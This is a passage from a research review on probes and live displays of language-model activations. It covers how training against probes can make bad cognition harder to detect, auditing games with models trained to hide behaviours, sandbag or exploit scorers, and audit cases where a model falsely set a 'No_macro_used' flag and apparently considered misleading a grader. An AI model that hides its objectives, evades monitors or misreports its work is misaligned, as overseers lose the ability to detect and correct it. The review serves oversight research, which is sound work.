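Training can change the direction a probe finds even when the probe isn't used in training. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a public version trained with GRPO on school mathematics. Probes fitted separately to the two models distinguished reasoning problems from factual questions with an AUROC of 1.00, but the cosine between their directions averaged only 0.445, an angle of about 64 degrees.

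The three-number example shows how this can happen. Positive sentences originally averaged (3, 5, 4) and negative ones (−3, 5, −4). Suppose that after training they average (3, 9, 0) and (−3, 1, 0), so the difference that was in the third activation is now in the second. The direction between the averages has rotated 69 degrees, from (0.6, 0, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.8, 0).

| Probe | Average positive score | Average negative score | Gap |
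|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe, before training | 5 | −5 | 10 |
| Original probe, after training | 1.8 | −1.8 | 3.6 |
| Refitted probe, after training | 9 | −1 | 10 |

The original probe's AUROC falls further when the scores of individual sentences vary more widely. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, it falls from almost 1 to about 0.90. With a standard deviation of 1, it falls only to 0.995. The refitted probe is almost perfect in both cases.

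This is why the angle alone doesn't show whether a monitor still works. In one model, Fel and colleagues' frozen-copy reward rotated the harmfulness direction by about 50 degrees, and the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84. When the gradient passed through the probe, the direction rotated only slightly more, by up to 62 degrees, but the original probe's AUROC was 0.30 after 400 updates, worse than chance. A refitted probe still reached at least 0.83.

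A simple classifier that used only the words in the questions also separated Nabi's two groups, with an AUROC of 0.99, so the probes may have detected vocabulary rather than anything about reasoning. The rotation is real either way, but it may be weak evidence of how training affects more abstract states such as deception.

### Should developers train on internal readouts?

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes about AI, calls training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". The argument behind this comes from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the passage, in which he concludes that "optimizing against an interpreted thought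 optimizes against interpretability".

The forum post *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares training a model against a probe to natural selection. This training removes the bad behaviours that the probe detects, while further training for new abilities keeps producing others. After many rounds, only the bad behaviours that the probe doesn't detect remain. The post would still allow the technique if developers ran their safety evaluations on the version from before the training against the probe, and released that version as widely as the new one.

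Libon and colleagues support using readouts in training. They argue that ordinary training rewards answers that look good, and that a capable model could learn to produce such answers without acquiring the intended values. They expect this to be harder when training also acts on the model's internals. Goodfire's *Intentional design* goes further, arguing that developers should use interpretability to control what a model learns from each piece of data. Goodfire sells this kind of work, and its researchers wrote the papers by Fel and colleagues and by Prasad and colleagues.

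In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda says he doesn't know whether using internals this way would do more good than harm in frontier models, but he thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. He expects little immediate risk because adapting a frontier company's training software would take a lot of work. A commenter on the post doubted this and asked why a company couldn't just use internals in the later stages of training.

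Both sides accept that training can break a probe. Fel and colleagues reply that it does so in a few recognisable ways, each of which a suitable new probe can detect. In a small artificial network, however, they found that repeatedly removing a concept's current direction during training led the network to encode the concept in a form that only a more complex probe, not a linear one, could read. This apparently did not happen in their language models, where more complex probes did little better than linear ones. They leave open whether the results hold for frontier models and longer training.

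The success of refitted probes is only partly reassuring, because refitting requires correctly labelled examples. Labelling is easy when a model either opens a forbidden file or doesn't. It is much harder for deception that people can't recognise without the probe, which is the case that worries the critics most. Fel and colleagues also tested the probes for the arithmetic game on text from the untrained model. This shows whether a probe still detects the old misbehaviour, but not whether it would detect a new kind that training had produced.

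Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor that plays no part in training. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment gives this some support. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for claiming, without proof, that a statement followed from a set of rules, and the model learned to make the claim even when it was false. No probe influenced the reward, and a probe fitted before training could still detect from the activations whether the statement followed.

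## Does a live view of internal activity change what evaluators do and conclude?

A monitor not used in training can still influence the person who reads it. In the earlier film example, seeing a reading of 40 changed only the evaluator's judgement of the reply, but the evaluator's next question changed the model's activations.

A live view can change how people judge a reply, what they say next, or both. To isolate the effect on judgement, an experimenter can give everyone the same finished transcript and show the readout to only half of them. To study the effect on what people say, the experimenter has to let them type freely and compare what the two groups write. Most of the available studies let people or AI agents interact freely and then record their conclusions, so their results mix the two effects.

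### A chatbot that displayed its guesses about the user

Chen and colleagues tested their dashboard, TalkTuner, on 19 people. They had trained its probes on conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. On new conversations of this kind, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. The dashboard showed "unknown" for each attribute until the chat contained enough information for a guess.

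Each participant asked for advice on an outfit for a party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used a plain chat window for one task, the dashboard for another, and the dashboard with controls for the third. Most participants were students or researchers, and all had used chatbots before.

The displayed profile was less accurate for these real users than for the simulated ones. After six turns, it was right 78% of the time on average for age, gender and education. Across all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). But a profile that is wrong about the user can still be a good readout of the model. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had assumed he was a woman.

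Some participants behaved differently because of the display. One said it made them analyse how they were speaking. Others used the controls to see what the chatbot would tell someone else, and nearly half of the participants found biased responses. A participant who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives set his socioeconomic status to "low" and got an eight-day itinerary. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male. These biases would be hard to discover in a plain chat window. However, the tests show how the model responds to steering, which may differ from how it treats users who really are poor or male.

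Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its profile of them was accurate. That is a doubtful basis for trust, since a chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still give them a bad exercise plan. The display could also reduce trust, especially when people found that the chatbot stereotyped them. Five participants said that seeing its guesses was uncomfortable.

People were more willing to use the dashboard than the plain chat window. However, they filled in questionnaires only after using the plain window and the version with controls, so we can't tell from their ratings how much they liked seeing the readout and how much they liked being able to change it. Chen and colleagues recorded the profile's accuracy, the questionnaire answers and what people said, but we can't tell from these how much the display changed the messages people wrote.

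*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) later tested a similar interface and confirmed that messages can change the readings. Before the test with people, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote messages meant to bring out particular personality traits in a chatbot. Averaged over ten batches of conversations, these messages moved the trait scores in the intended directions. Participants, split into groups with different display conditions, then chatted freely in two sessions and tried to notice changes in the chatbot's personality.

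The study's title reports that the display improved users' calibration, meaning how well their impressions matched changes in the model's behaviour. The value of this improvement depends on how researchers measure the behaviour. If they use the displayed score, users can improve just by reading it off the screen.

### Three things a display can improve

Seeing a readout can make evaluators more accurate, more confident, or more likely to agree with it, and each change can happen without the others. Suppose an evaluator classifies ten transcripts as honest or deceptive and gets seven right. A probe also gets seven right, and the two agree on six transcripts. If the evaluator sees the probe's verdicts and copies them all, agreement rises from six to ten, but the evaluator still gets only seven right. The evaluator's confidence will probably rise too, because two sources now seem to support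 every verdict.

The display could have helped more than that. With these numbers, the evaluator and the probe are both right on five transcripts, each is right alone on two, and both are wrong on one. Someone who always knew which of the two to rely on would get nine of the ten right. So the useful skill is recognising when the readout is wrong, and a measure of agreement can't detect that skill.

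### Auditors with and without access to internals

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden behaviour and ask auditors to find it. The researchers know the answer, so they can measure the auditors' accuracy. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to compare tools, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent that could repeat the audit thousands of times.

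The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents describing it. The researchers also used two methods to stop the models confessing. Combining these with the two ways of learning gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 target models in total.

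The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The auditor audited every target 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Each had another model write many varied prompts, ran them on the target and returned the results, without using the target's activations.

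Five tools used the target's activations. Three provided readouts:

- **Sparse autoencoders** listed the features active at each point in the text.
- **The logit lens** translated activations from a middle layer into the words they would predict.
- **Activation oracles**, language models trained to interpret activations, described them in words.

The other two tools steered the target so that the agent could compare the target's normal replies with its steered ones. The next table gives the average effect of the five tools.

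| How the target learned its behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average change in success compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Imitating replies that reveal nothing | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Example conversations | Imitating replies that reveal nothing | less than one point |
| Invented documents | The same, with confessions also penalised | −3.5 points |
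| Example conversations | The same, with confessions also penalised | −3.8 points |

These averages combine tools of very different quality. Activation oracles and one form of steering each beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

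AuditBench doesn't measure how often an auditor accuses a harmless model, since every model it tests is hiding something. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), human auditors had to distinguish harmless models from models that hid their abilities. The auditors judged only one of five models correctly in the first phase and found their deception probes' results hard to trust, partly because the probes were difficult to interpret and calibrate.

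### Useful evidence that doesn't help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an auditing agent. In one test, a model made ten guesses from a fixed set of the tool's outputs. In another, a judge who knew the hidden behaviour decided whether individual outputs pointed towards it. Some tools did well in these tests but didn't improve the full audits, a discrepancy the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

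One reason is that evidence is easier to recognise when you know the answer. A target that cheated on programming tests had active features related to the format of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue. The agents responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

The clue worked much better with a target that was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent found this scepticism in one of 16 audits of one version of the target. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight. The readout listed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of governmental systems, so the agent questioned the target about AI policy until the bias appeared in its answers. The agent succeeded in 14 audits with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two of the tools that only generated prompts.

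A display can also draw auditors away from questions they would otherwise have asked. One tool gave the agent summaries of earlier conversations between the target and Petri, an automated testing system. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself. Agents with the summaries found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 audits, compared with 60 for agents with chat alone, but they found a habit of deferring to users in 41 audits, compared with 17.

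Petri's summaries describe text, not activations, but a live view of activations could have the same effect. If a dashboard has a dial for deception and none for animal welfare, an evaluator will probably ask more about deception.

Evaluators can also easily credit a readout with information that was available in the text. *Pando* (2026) addresses this by giving predictors the same ten questions and answers from a model, with or without internal tools, and asking them to predict its decisions on new inputs. When the model explained itself truthfully, predictors without the tools did at least as well as those with them. Internal access helped only when the readout isolated the features that determined the model's decisions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise reports that activation oracles have not given interpretability agents clear gains.

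All these audits are of behaviours that researchers planted, usually through narrow training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can depend heavily on how the researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage carries over to behaviours that arise naturally.

### Activations described in sentences

Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release provides some examples of readouts applied to behaviour that nobody had planted. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that turns the activations for one token into a few short paragraphs. It uses two modified copies of the model:

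1. The first copy receives the activations in place of a word and writes a description of them.
2. The second copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations.
3. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction.

This procedure doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. The first copy was also initially trained to imitate summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text, so its descriptions would sound plausible even if some were wrong.

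The descriptions were useful when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. They suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker even before the message mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. These examples are evidence for the faulty-data explanation that doesn't depend on the descriptions.

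Another case shows how a live view could mislead. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions of its internal activity at the reported answer referred to deception. An evaluator watching them live might have concluded that the model had planned to deceive the user.

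Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that these references didn't appear before the answer, and concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. They then used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graphs indicated that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and gave that answer more weight than the tool's result. This supports a more innocent explanation of where the number came from, although the model still did not report what the tool had returned.

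A readout may also suggest a motive for behaviour that is already visible. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro (a kind of programming shortcut) in a task that forbade macros, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". Anyone who read the code carefully could see the contradiction. According to the readout's descriptions, the model was also thinking about how to mislead a grader, which never appeared in its output.

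### Can anyone check a description of a thought?

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading, and training didn't reduce the rate. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. An evaluator can use these patterns to judge which claims to trust, but the researchers tested them only on claims about the text, such as whether a passage mentions a particular king. Those are easy to check, but there is no comparable way to check a claim that the model suspects a test.

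So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether descriptions of such suspicion changed when they should. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each of Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the response if any of them described the model as thinking it was being tested. This method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The method flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations.

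The rule of flagging any response with one positive description is sensitive to errors. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one among 50 would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39

Such a method would flag 39% of harmless responses. The low rate in coding sessions suggests that false alarms were much rarer there, but the rate could differ on text that looks like an exam.

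Two further checks supported the measure. Steering Opus 4.6 towards awareness of being tested increased the number of flagged responses, and steering it away reduced it. When the researchers rewrote prompts to look more realistic, the rate of flagged responses stayed the same or fell on all 11 evaluations they tried, although some differences were small enough to be noise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested. On one evaluation, in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the method flagged fewer responses than a simple reading of the text did.

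They also tested the tool with auditing agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The target was a version of Marks and colleagues' model that exploited supposed errors in the systems that score a model's answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. In earlier work, finding this objective had depended on access to the training data. Agents that could read the descriptions sometimes found it without that access, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The descriptions also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data, but they didn't help agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training. That data included invented documents about the scoring errors, which those agents often found almost immediately. The descriptions didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

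The scoring may have somewhat favoured agents that had the descriptions. An agent succeeded if its report established that the target knew about these scoring errors as a documented phenomenon, which was true because the researchers had planted that knowledge. The researchers had also added a clause that credited evidence from the target's internals, so agents with the descriptions had an extra way to establish this. Their higher success rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean they understood the target's behaviour better.

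### Do visible workings help people catch mistakes?

Before anyone built a live view of a chatbot, researchers had studied how seeing a model's workings affects people's judgement. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula that added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the amounts in the formula. The formula used either two features or eight.

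People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature formula. The formula was more accurate than they were, so they would have done better to follow it more closely.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see this amount corrected the price less than people who couldn't, even though seeing it could have helped them notice the problem. The same thing happened in a second experiment, which used prices closer to those in the rest of the United States.

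In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were slightly more confident in its predictions than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature formula, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow it any more closely. The difference in confidence disappeared in the second experiment.

Agreement can also occur without influence. If someone would have valued an apartment at $1.4 million anyway, their agreement with a prediction of $1.4 million doesn't mean that they relied on it. In the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore asked for estimates before mentioning the formula and again after showing its prediction. They then calculated how far each person had moved towards the prediction:

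weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Seeing the two-feature formula didn't meaningfully change this weight compared with seeing only the eight-feature formula's output.

People who saw the formulas were better at correcting mistakes in this experiment than in the first two, perhaps because they had already noticed the strange apartments while making their own estimates. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out the unusual layouts almost removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. This suggests the extra numbers had distracted people rather than persuaded them. A live view with dozens of changing features could similarly distract an evaluator from an odd reply. Unlike any probe, though, the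 apartment formula was a complete and correct account of how the model worked, so a live view could also mislead evaluators in ways these experiments didn't test.

### Explanations that explain nothing

Even an empty explanation can persuade people. In an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), people waiting at a photocopier were more willing to agree to a small request to go ahead of them when the person added "because I have to make copies", which gives no real reason. According to *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021), raising the stakes removed the effect of empty reasons but not of informative ones, so inattention may explain why empty reasons work.

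Researchers have since tested similar explanations with software. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one study in which empty explanations made a recommendation system seem as trustworthy as real ones did, and another in which they strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. But people learning chess puzzles performed significantly better with useful explanations than with empty ones. Trust and agreement can be poor measures of how much people learn from an explanation.

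People sometimes notice that an explanation is bad. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), random explanations reduced people's stated trust in a classifier that was right about three quarters of the time, while explanations that reflected how it worked didn't significantly reduce that trust. None of the explanations made people trust a classifier that was almost always wrong. An evaluator who keeps seeing absurd readings would probably learn to ignore them too, so readings that are plausible but wrong are more dangerous.

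Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured acceptance and accuracy separately. They gave high school graduates AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems that few of them could solve. Half the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw the answers alone or with one kind of explanation. In this table, the acceptance of wrong answers is calculated from the other figures.

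| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| An argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| The model's written reasoning | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", though their figures only partly support this. Both kinds of explanation made people accept more answers, but most of the additional accepted answers were correct, and accuracy rose slightly. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest when people saw no explanation (47.3%). The differences are also uncertain because each group judged about 100 wrong answers. The standard error of a difference between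 two groups is therefore about seven percentage points, more than the gap between 53% and 58%.

The two-sided explanation is still the most promising. It produced the same accuracy as the model's written reasoning, with fewer wrong answers accepted. A live view that shows a single deception score resembles a one-sided argument, because it gives the evaluator no reason to doubt the score.

### Would a fake display do just as well?

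The best argument for live views is that a readout can suggest a hypothesis nobody would have formed from the transcript. The Russian reply led researchers to faulty training data, and a list of active features led agents to a hidden bias about regulation. In both cases, the auditors then confirmed the hypothesis with other evidence. The argument is much weaker when evaluators base their verdict on the readout alone. An evaluator who had stopped at the word "deception" would have misunderstood the arithmetic case, and agents that relied on Petri's summaries missed behaviour they would probably have found by asking their own questions.

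No published experiment appears to randomly assign evaluators to a real or sham live view of a language model's internal activity. Comparisons with no display can't fully answer the question, because a display might help just by making people pay closer attention or ask more questions. In the bogus pipeline, a machine that measured nothing changed people's answers. Similarly, evaluators who believe they can see inside a model might question it more persistently, and so find more hidden behaviour even if the readings were invented.

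## How can such effects be tested for?

The experiments so far don't seem to have compared a real live view with a sham one, or a running score with no score. An experimenter can make both comparisons by creating versions of the same situation that differ in one respect at a time. This is easier with models than with people, because software can copy a conversation exactly and continue each copy differently.

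### Five copies of one conversation

Martorell and Bianchi used a simple form of this method when they asked their rating question in a copy of the conversation. Testing a displayed reading takes more copies. The experimenter stops a conversation after one of the model's replies, computes the probe's reading of that reply, and continues five copies as follows:

1. **No message:** the user adds nothing.
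2. **Neutral message:** the user makes a remark about as long as the question in the third copy, with no question in it.
3. **Question:** the user asks the model how positive its last reply was.
4. **Question with a random reading:** the same question follows a line such as "Score: 62", where the number has nothing to do with this conversation.
5. **Question with the true reading:** the line contains the reading the probe actually gave.

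To compare the copies, the experimenter needs probe scores for the same words in each. The software can insert a sentence that fits every copy, such as "Let me think about that for a moment", as the model's next reply and average the probe score over it. In the first copy, the sentence continues the model's last reply, so comparing the first two copies measures the combined effect of the message and of starting a new turn.

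In this invented example, the readings have a standard deviation of 10 in every copy, and their averages over many conversations are as follows.

| Copy | Average reading | Change from the row above | What the change measures | Independent runs needed per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 50 | | | |
| Neutral message | 53 | +3 | Any new message | 175 |
| Question | 58 | +5 | A question about the state | 63 |
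| Question with a random reading | 60 | +2 | Seeing a number | 393 |
| Question with the true reading | 61 | +1 | The number's accuracy | 1,570 |

Only 3 points of the 11-point rise between the first and last copies depend on the display, and only 1 depends on the number being right. An experimenter who ran only those two copies might credit the whole rise to the readout.

The 5 points for the question may not depend on what the question is about. Martorell and Bianchi found that a question about the length of a reply shifted their probe readings as much as questions about the model's state did. A sixth copy with an unrelated rating question would show whether the subject matters.

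### How many conversations does it take?

The last column of the table gives the number of runs that would detect each difference 80% of the time, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out this kind of calculation for language model evaluations. If every run uses a different conversation, the number needed in each copy is

n = 2(1.960 + 0.842)² σ² / δ²

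Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference to detect. The 1.960 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. For the one-point effect of accuracy,

n = 2 × 7.85 × 10² / 1² = 1,570

Most of the variation in this calculation comes from differences between conversations, and copying removes much of it. If a cheerful conversation scores high in both copies, its cheerfulness cancels when the experimenter subtracts one reading from the other. With a correlation of ρ between the copies, the variance of the difference is

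σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.9, this is 2 × 100 × 0.1 = 20. The number of matched pairs is then

n = 7.85 × 20 / 1² = 157

So 157 conversations, each copied twice, do the work of 3,140 separate ones.

The correlation of 0.9 is also invented, and a pilot study should measure it. Readings from copies that differ only in two digits may well correlate that strongly, but readings from copies with different messages may not. Martorell and Bianchi found a correlation of 0.12 between readings after a rating question and readings after an ordinary message. At that correlation, detecting a one-point difference would take about 1,380 pairs, so copying would barely reduce the sample needed. The effect of their question was large enough to detect without many pairs.

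When the model writes its own replies, the experimenter can keep the copies similar by giving them the same random numbers for choosing words. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) found that this can reduce the number of samples needed to compare different models. Sharing random numbers helps less after the copies choose different words, because each then continues from its own text.

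The 157 pairs must also come from 157 different conversations. Sixteen pairs from each of ten conversations would give 160 pairs, but they would mostly reflect the particular topics and wording of those ten conversations. Martorell and Bianchi therefore resampled whole topics, not single turns, to estimate their uncertainty. Evaluations often understate uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the differences between adjacently ranked models were not statistically significant.

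### Choosing the random number

If the random readings are spread evenly from 0 to 100 while the true ones cluster around 50, the one-point difference might come from the extreme numbers rather than from accuracy. A better method is to shuffle the true readings so that each conversation gets another conversation's reading. Both copies then contain the same numbers and differ only in which conversation each number is attached to.

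If a score is shown only once, its accuracy can matter only through how well the score matches the model's preceding reply. For example, a model might react differently to "Score: 20" after a cheerful reply than after a gloomy one. To test whether a model can learn from accurate readings, the experimenter has to show them over several rounds, so that each new score reflects what the model did after the last one.

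Sham feedback over several rounds should look like real feedback but not respond to the model. Replaying the scores from a real session doesn't achieve this if the reply is fixed and the software involves no randomness. Baldelli and colleagues noted that the sham session would then be identical to the real one. Replay can work if the model writes its own replies with some randomness, because the text of the two sessions will soon differ. But the sessions become identical again if the experimenter uses the same random numbers for both to reduce the number of samples needed.

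The alternative is to replay scores from a session that used a different sentence. Neurofeedback researchers call this a yoked sham, and *A protocol for MIndfulness-based Neurofeedback to augment DBT psychotherapy for adults* explains that it gives both groups the same amount of apparent success. Baldelli and colleagues worried about choosing the sentence arbitrarily. An experimenter can avoid this by picking the other session at random and repeating the comparison with several such sessions.

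Experimenters who use a yoked sham should still check that the replayed signal does not track the recipient's own. In a neurofeedback trial for Huntington's disease, *Activity or connectivity?* confirmed that each sham participant's brain signal correlated only very weakly with the signal they saw. The same check is essential with language models because their readings often drift. If readings rise in every session, as they did in Aoki and colleagues' sentiment experiments, a replayed series will roughly match the model's own readings simply because both rise. The experimenter should therefore remove the average drift before calculating the correlation.

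### Opposite objectives

A model told to maximise a score may produce a higher reading simply because it has read the word "maximise". The usual remedy is to test both directions, either by reversing the scale, as Aoki and colleagues did, or by reversing the instruction, as Baldelli and colleagues did for their objective difference. Using both reversals gives four kinds of session, one for each combination of scale and instruction.

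| Instruction | Scale | Reading that would satisfy the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise | Ordinary | Higher |
| Maximise | Reversed | Lower |
| Minimise | Ordinary | Lower |
| Minimise | Reversed | Higher |

The experimenter averages the two sessions that call for a higher reading and subtracts the average of the two that call for a lower one. Each average includes one session with the word "maximise" and one with the reversed scale, so neither the word nor the scale can produce a difference by itself.

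This design doesn't remove the effect of seeing success, because a model whose sentiment readings drift upwards will see success only in the two sessions that call for a higher reading. A yoked sham for each kind of session controls for this, because the sham model sees the same sequence of successes and failures without having caused it.

### Fixed replies, disclosure and the wrong concept

The inserted sentence prevents the model from changing the reading by changing its words. Repeating the experiment with free replies shows how much of the total effect depends on the text. The experimenter should start without written reasoning before the reply, because reasoning adds a lot of noise. When Baldelli and colleagues let models reason before a fixed sentence, their confidence intervals became several points wide.

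The effect of telling a model what is being measured needs to be tested separately, because a description can change a reading even when no score is shown. When Baldelli and colleagues tested safety monitors, their disclosed instructions named the monitored concept and suggested an internal strategy for moving the score. Only Qwen3.5-27B moved the scores in the instructed direction without reasoning first. The shift was about one point and came from sessions in which the model had not been told what the score measured. Three other models moved the scores slightly in the wrong direction, mostly in the disclosed sessions, where the instruction to lower the score raised it. Perhaps naming a concept such as deception activates it regardless of the instruction.

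An experimenter can separate the effect of the description from that of the score by mislabeling the score in some sessions. All sessions display a formality reading, but it is labeled "formality" in one group and "positivity" in the other. If positivity rises only in the second group, the description is responsible.

Showing the model an accurate reading of a different concept also tests whether it needs feedback about the one under study. In *Enhanced attention-related alertness following right anterior insular cortex neurofeedback training*, one control group saw feedback from the visual cortex instead of the region under study, and another practised mental strategies with no feedback. *Activity or connectivity?* did not use feedback from another region as a control because training one brain region might affect others.

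Probes have the same problem. The cosines between the directions of Martorell and Bianchi's four probes ranged from −0.45 to 0.54, so a change along one could easily show up in another. Using a single wrong concept is therefore risky. *The Potential of Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy-Based Neurofeedback* describes a solution from brain research in which each control participant gets a target chosen at random from a set, so that the peculiarities of any one target average out. With a language model, the set could contain hundreds of directions.

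### Outcomes and checks

A higher reading after all these controls would show that the display affected the reading. To support the claim that the state changed, the experimenter also needs the other evidence described earlier and an outcome that doesn't come from the probe, such as which of two activities the model chooses. Similarly, when studying altered activations, Ferrara separately measures whether the model still answers the original question correctly, whether its behaviour or representations change, and whether it can report the change. A model can react to a change without being able to describe it, so a single outcome could easily mislead.

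The procedure also needs testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* builds on an earlier method that included two useful checks. A null test compares two samples from the same model under the same conditions, so any apparent effect must be noise. A positive control introduces a known effect to see whether the method detects it. Here, the experimenter could steer some copies of the model just enough to raise their readings by one point. If the analysis doesn't detect that increase, its failure to find an effect of accuracy is only weak evidence that there is none.

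The earlier method also fixed in advance how small a difference would count as no difference. This matters because a result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the experiment was too small. Suppose the experimenter decides beforehand to ignore effects smaller than one point, and 157 matched pairs give a difference of 0.1. The standard error is √(20/157) = 0.36, so the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.7. The whole interval lies between −1 and 1, so the experimenter can conclude that any effect is too small to matter.

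Running every control at once would take a great many sessions. Baldelli and colleagues' free-writing experiment alone took 168,000. It makes more sense to start with the five copies and add a control only when there is an effect that it could help explain.

### Three displays for evaluators

A test of live views needs transcripts for which the experimenter knows the right answer, including some from harmless models. It could run as follows:

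1. Each evaluator reads a finished transcript with no display and records a verdict and a level of confidence.
2. The software then randomly shows the real readings, readings from another transcript, or nothing. Everyone gets the same extra time.
3. The evaluator records a second verdict.
4. Afterwards, the evaluator guesses whether the display was real.

The group with no display is necessary because people may give better verdicts on a second look even without new information. The shuffled display has the same dials, labels and movement as the real one, so it tests how people act when they believe they can see inside the model but can't.

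Both comparisons matter because a shuffled display can make evaluators less accurate. In an invented example, evaluators are right 65% of the time with no display, 60% with shuffled readings and 70% with real ones. The real display seems to add 10 points when compared with the shuffled one, but 5 of those points are there because the shuffled readings misled evaluators. Someone deciding whether to install the display should expect an improvement of 5 points. Detecting that improvement 80% of the time would take about 1,370 independent verdicts in each condition. It would take more if each evaluator judged many transcripts, because one person's verdicts tend to be similar.

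Recording a verdict before the display appears follows a practice from forensic science called linear sequential unmasking. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert, who should study the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. Information about a case can bias even specialists. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study in which researchers led fingerprint examiners to believe that a suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints.

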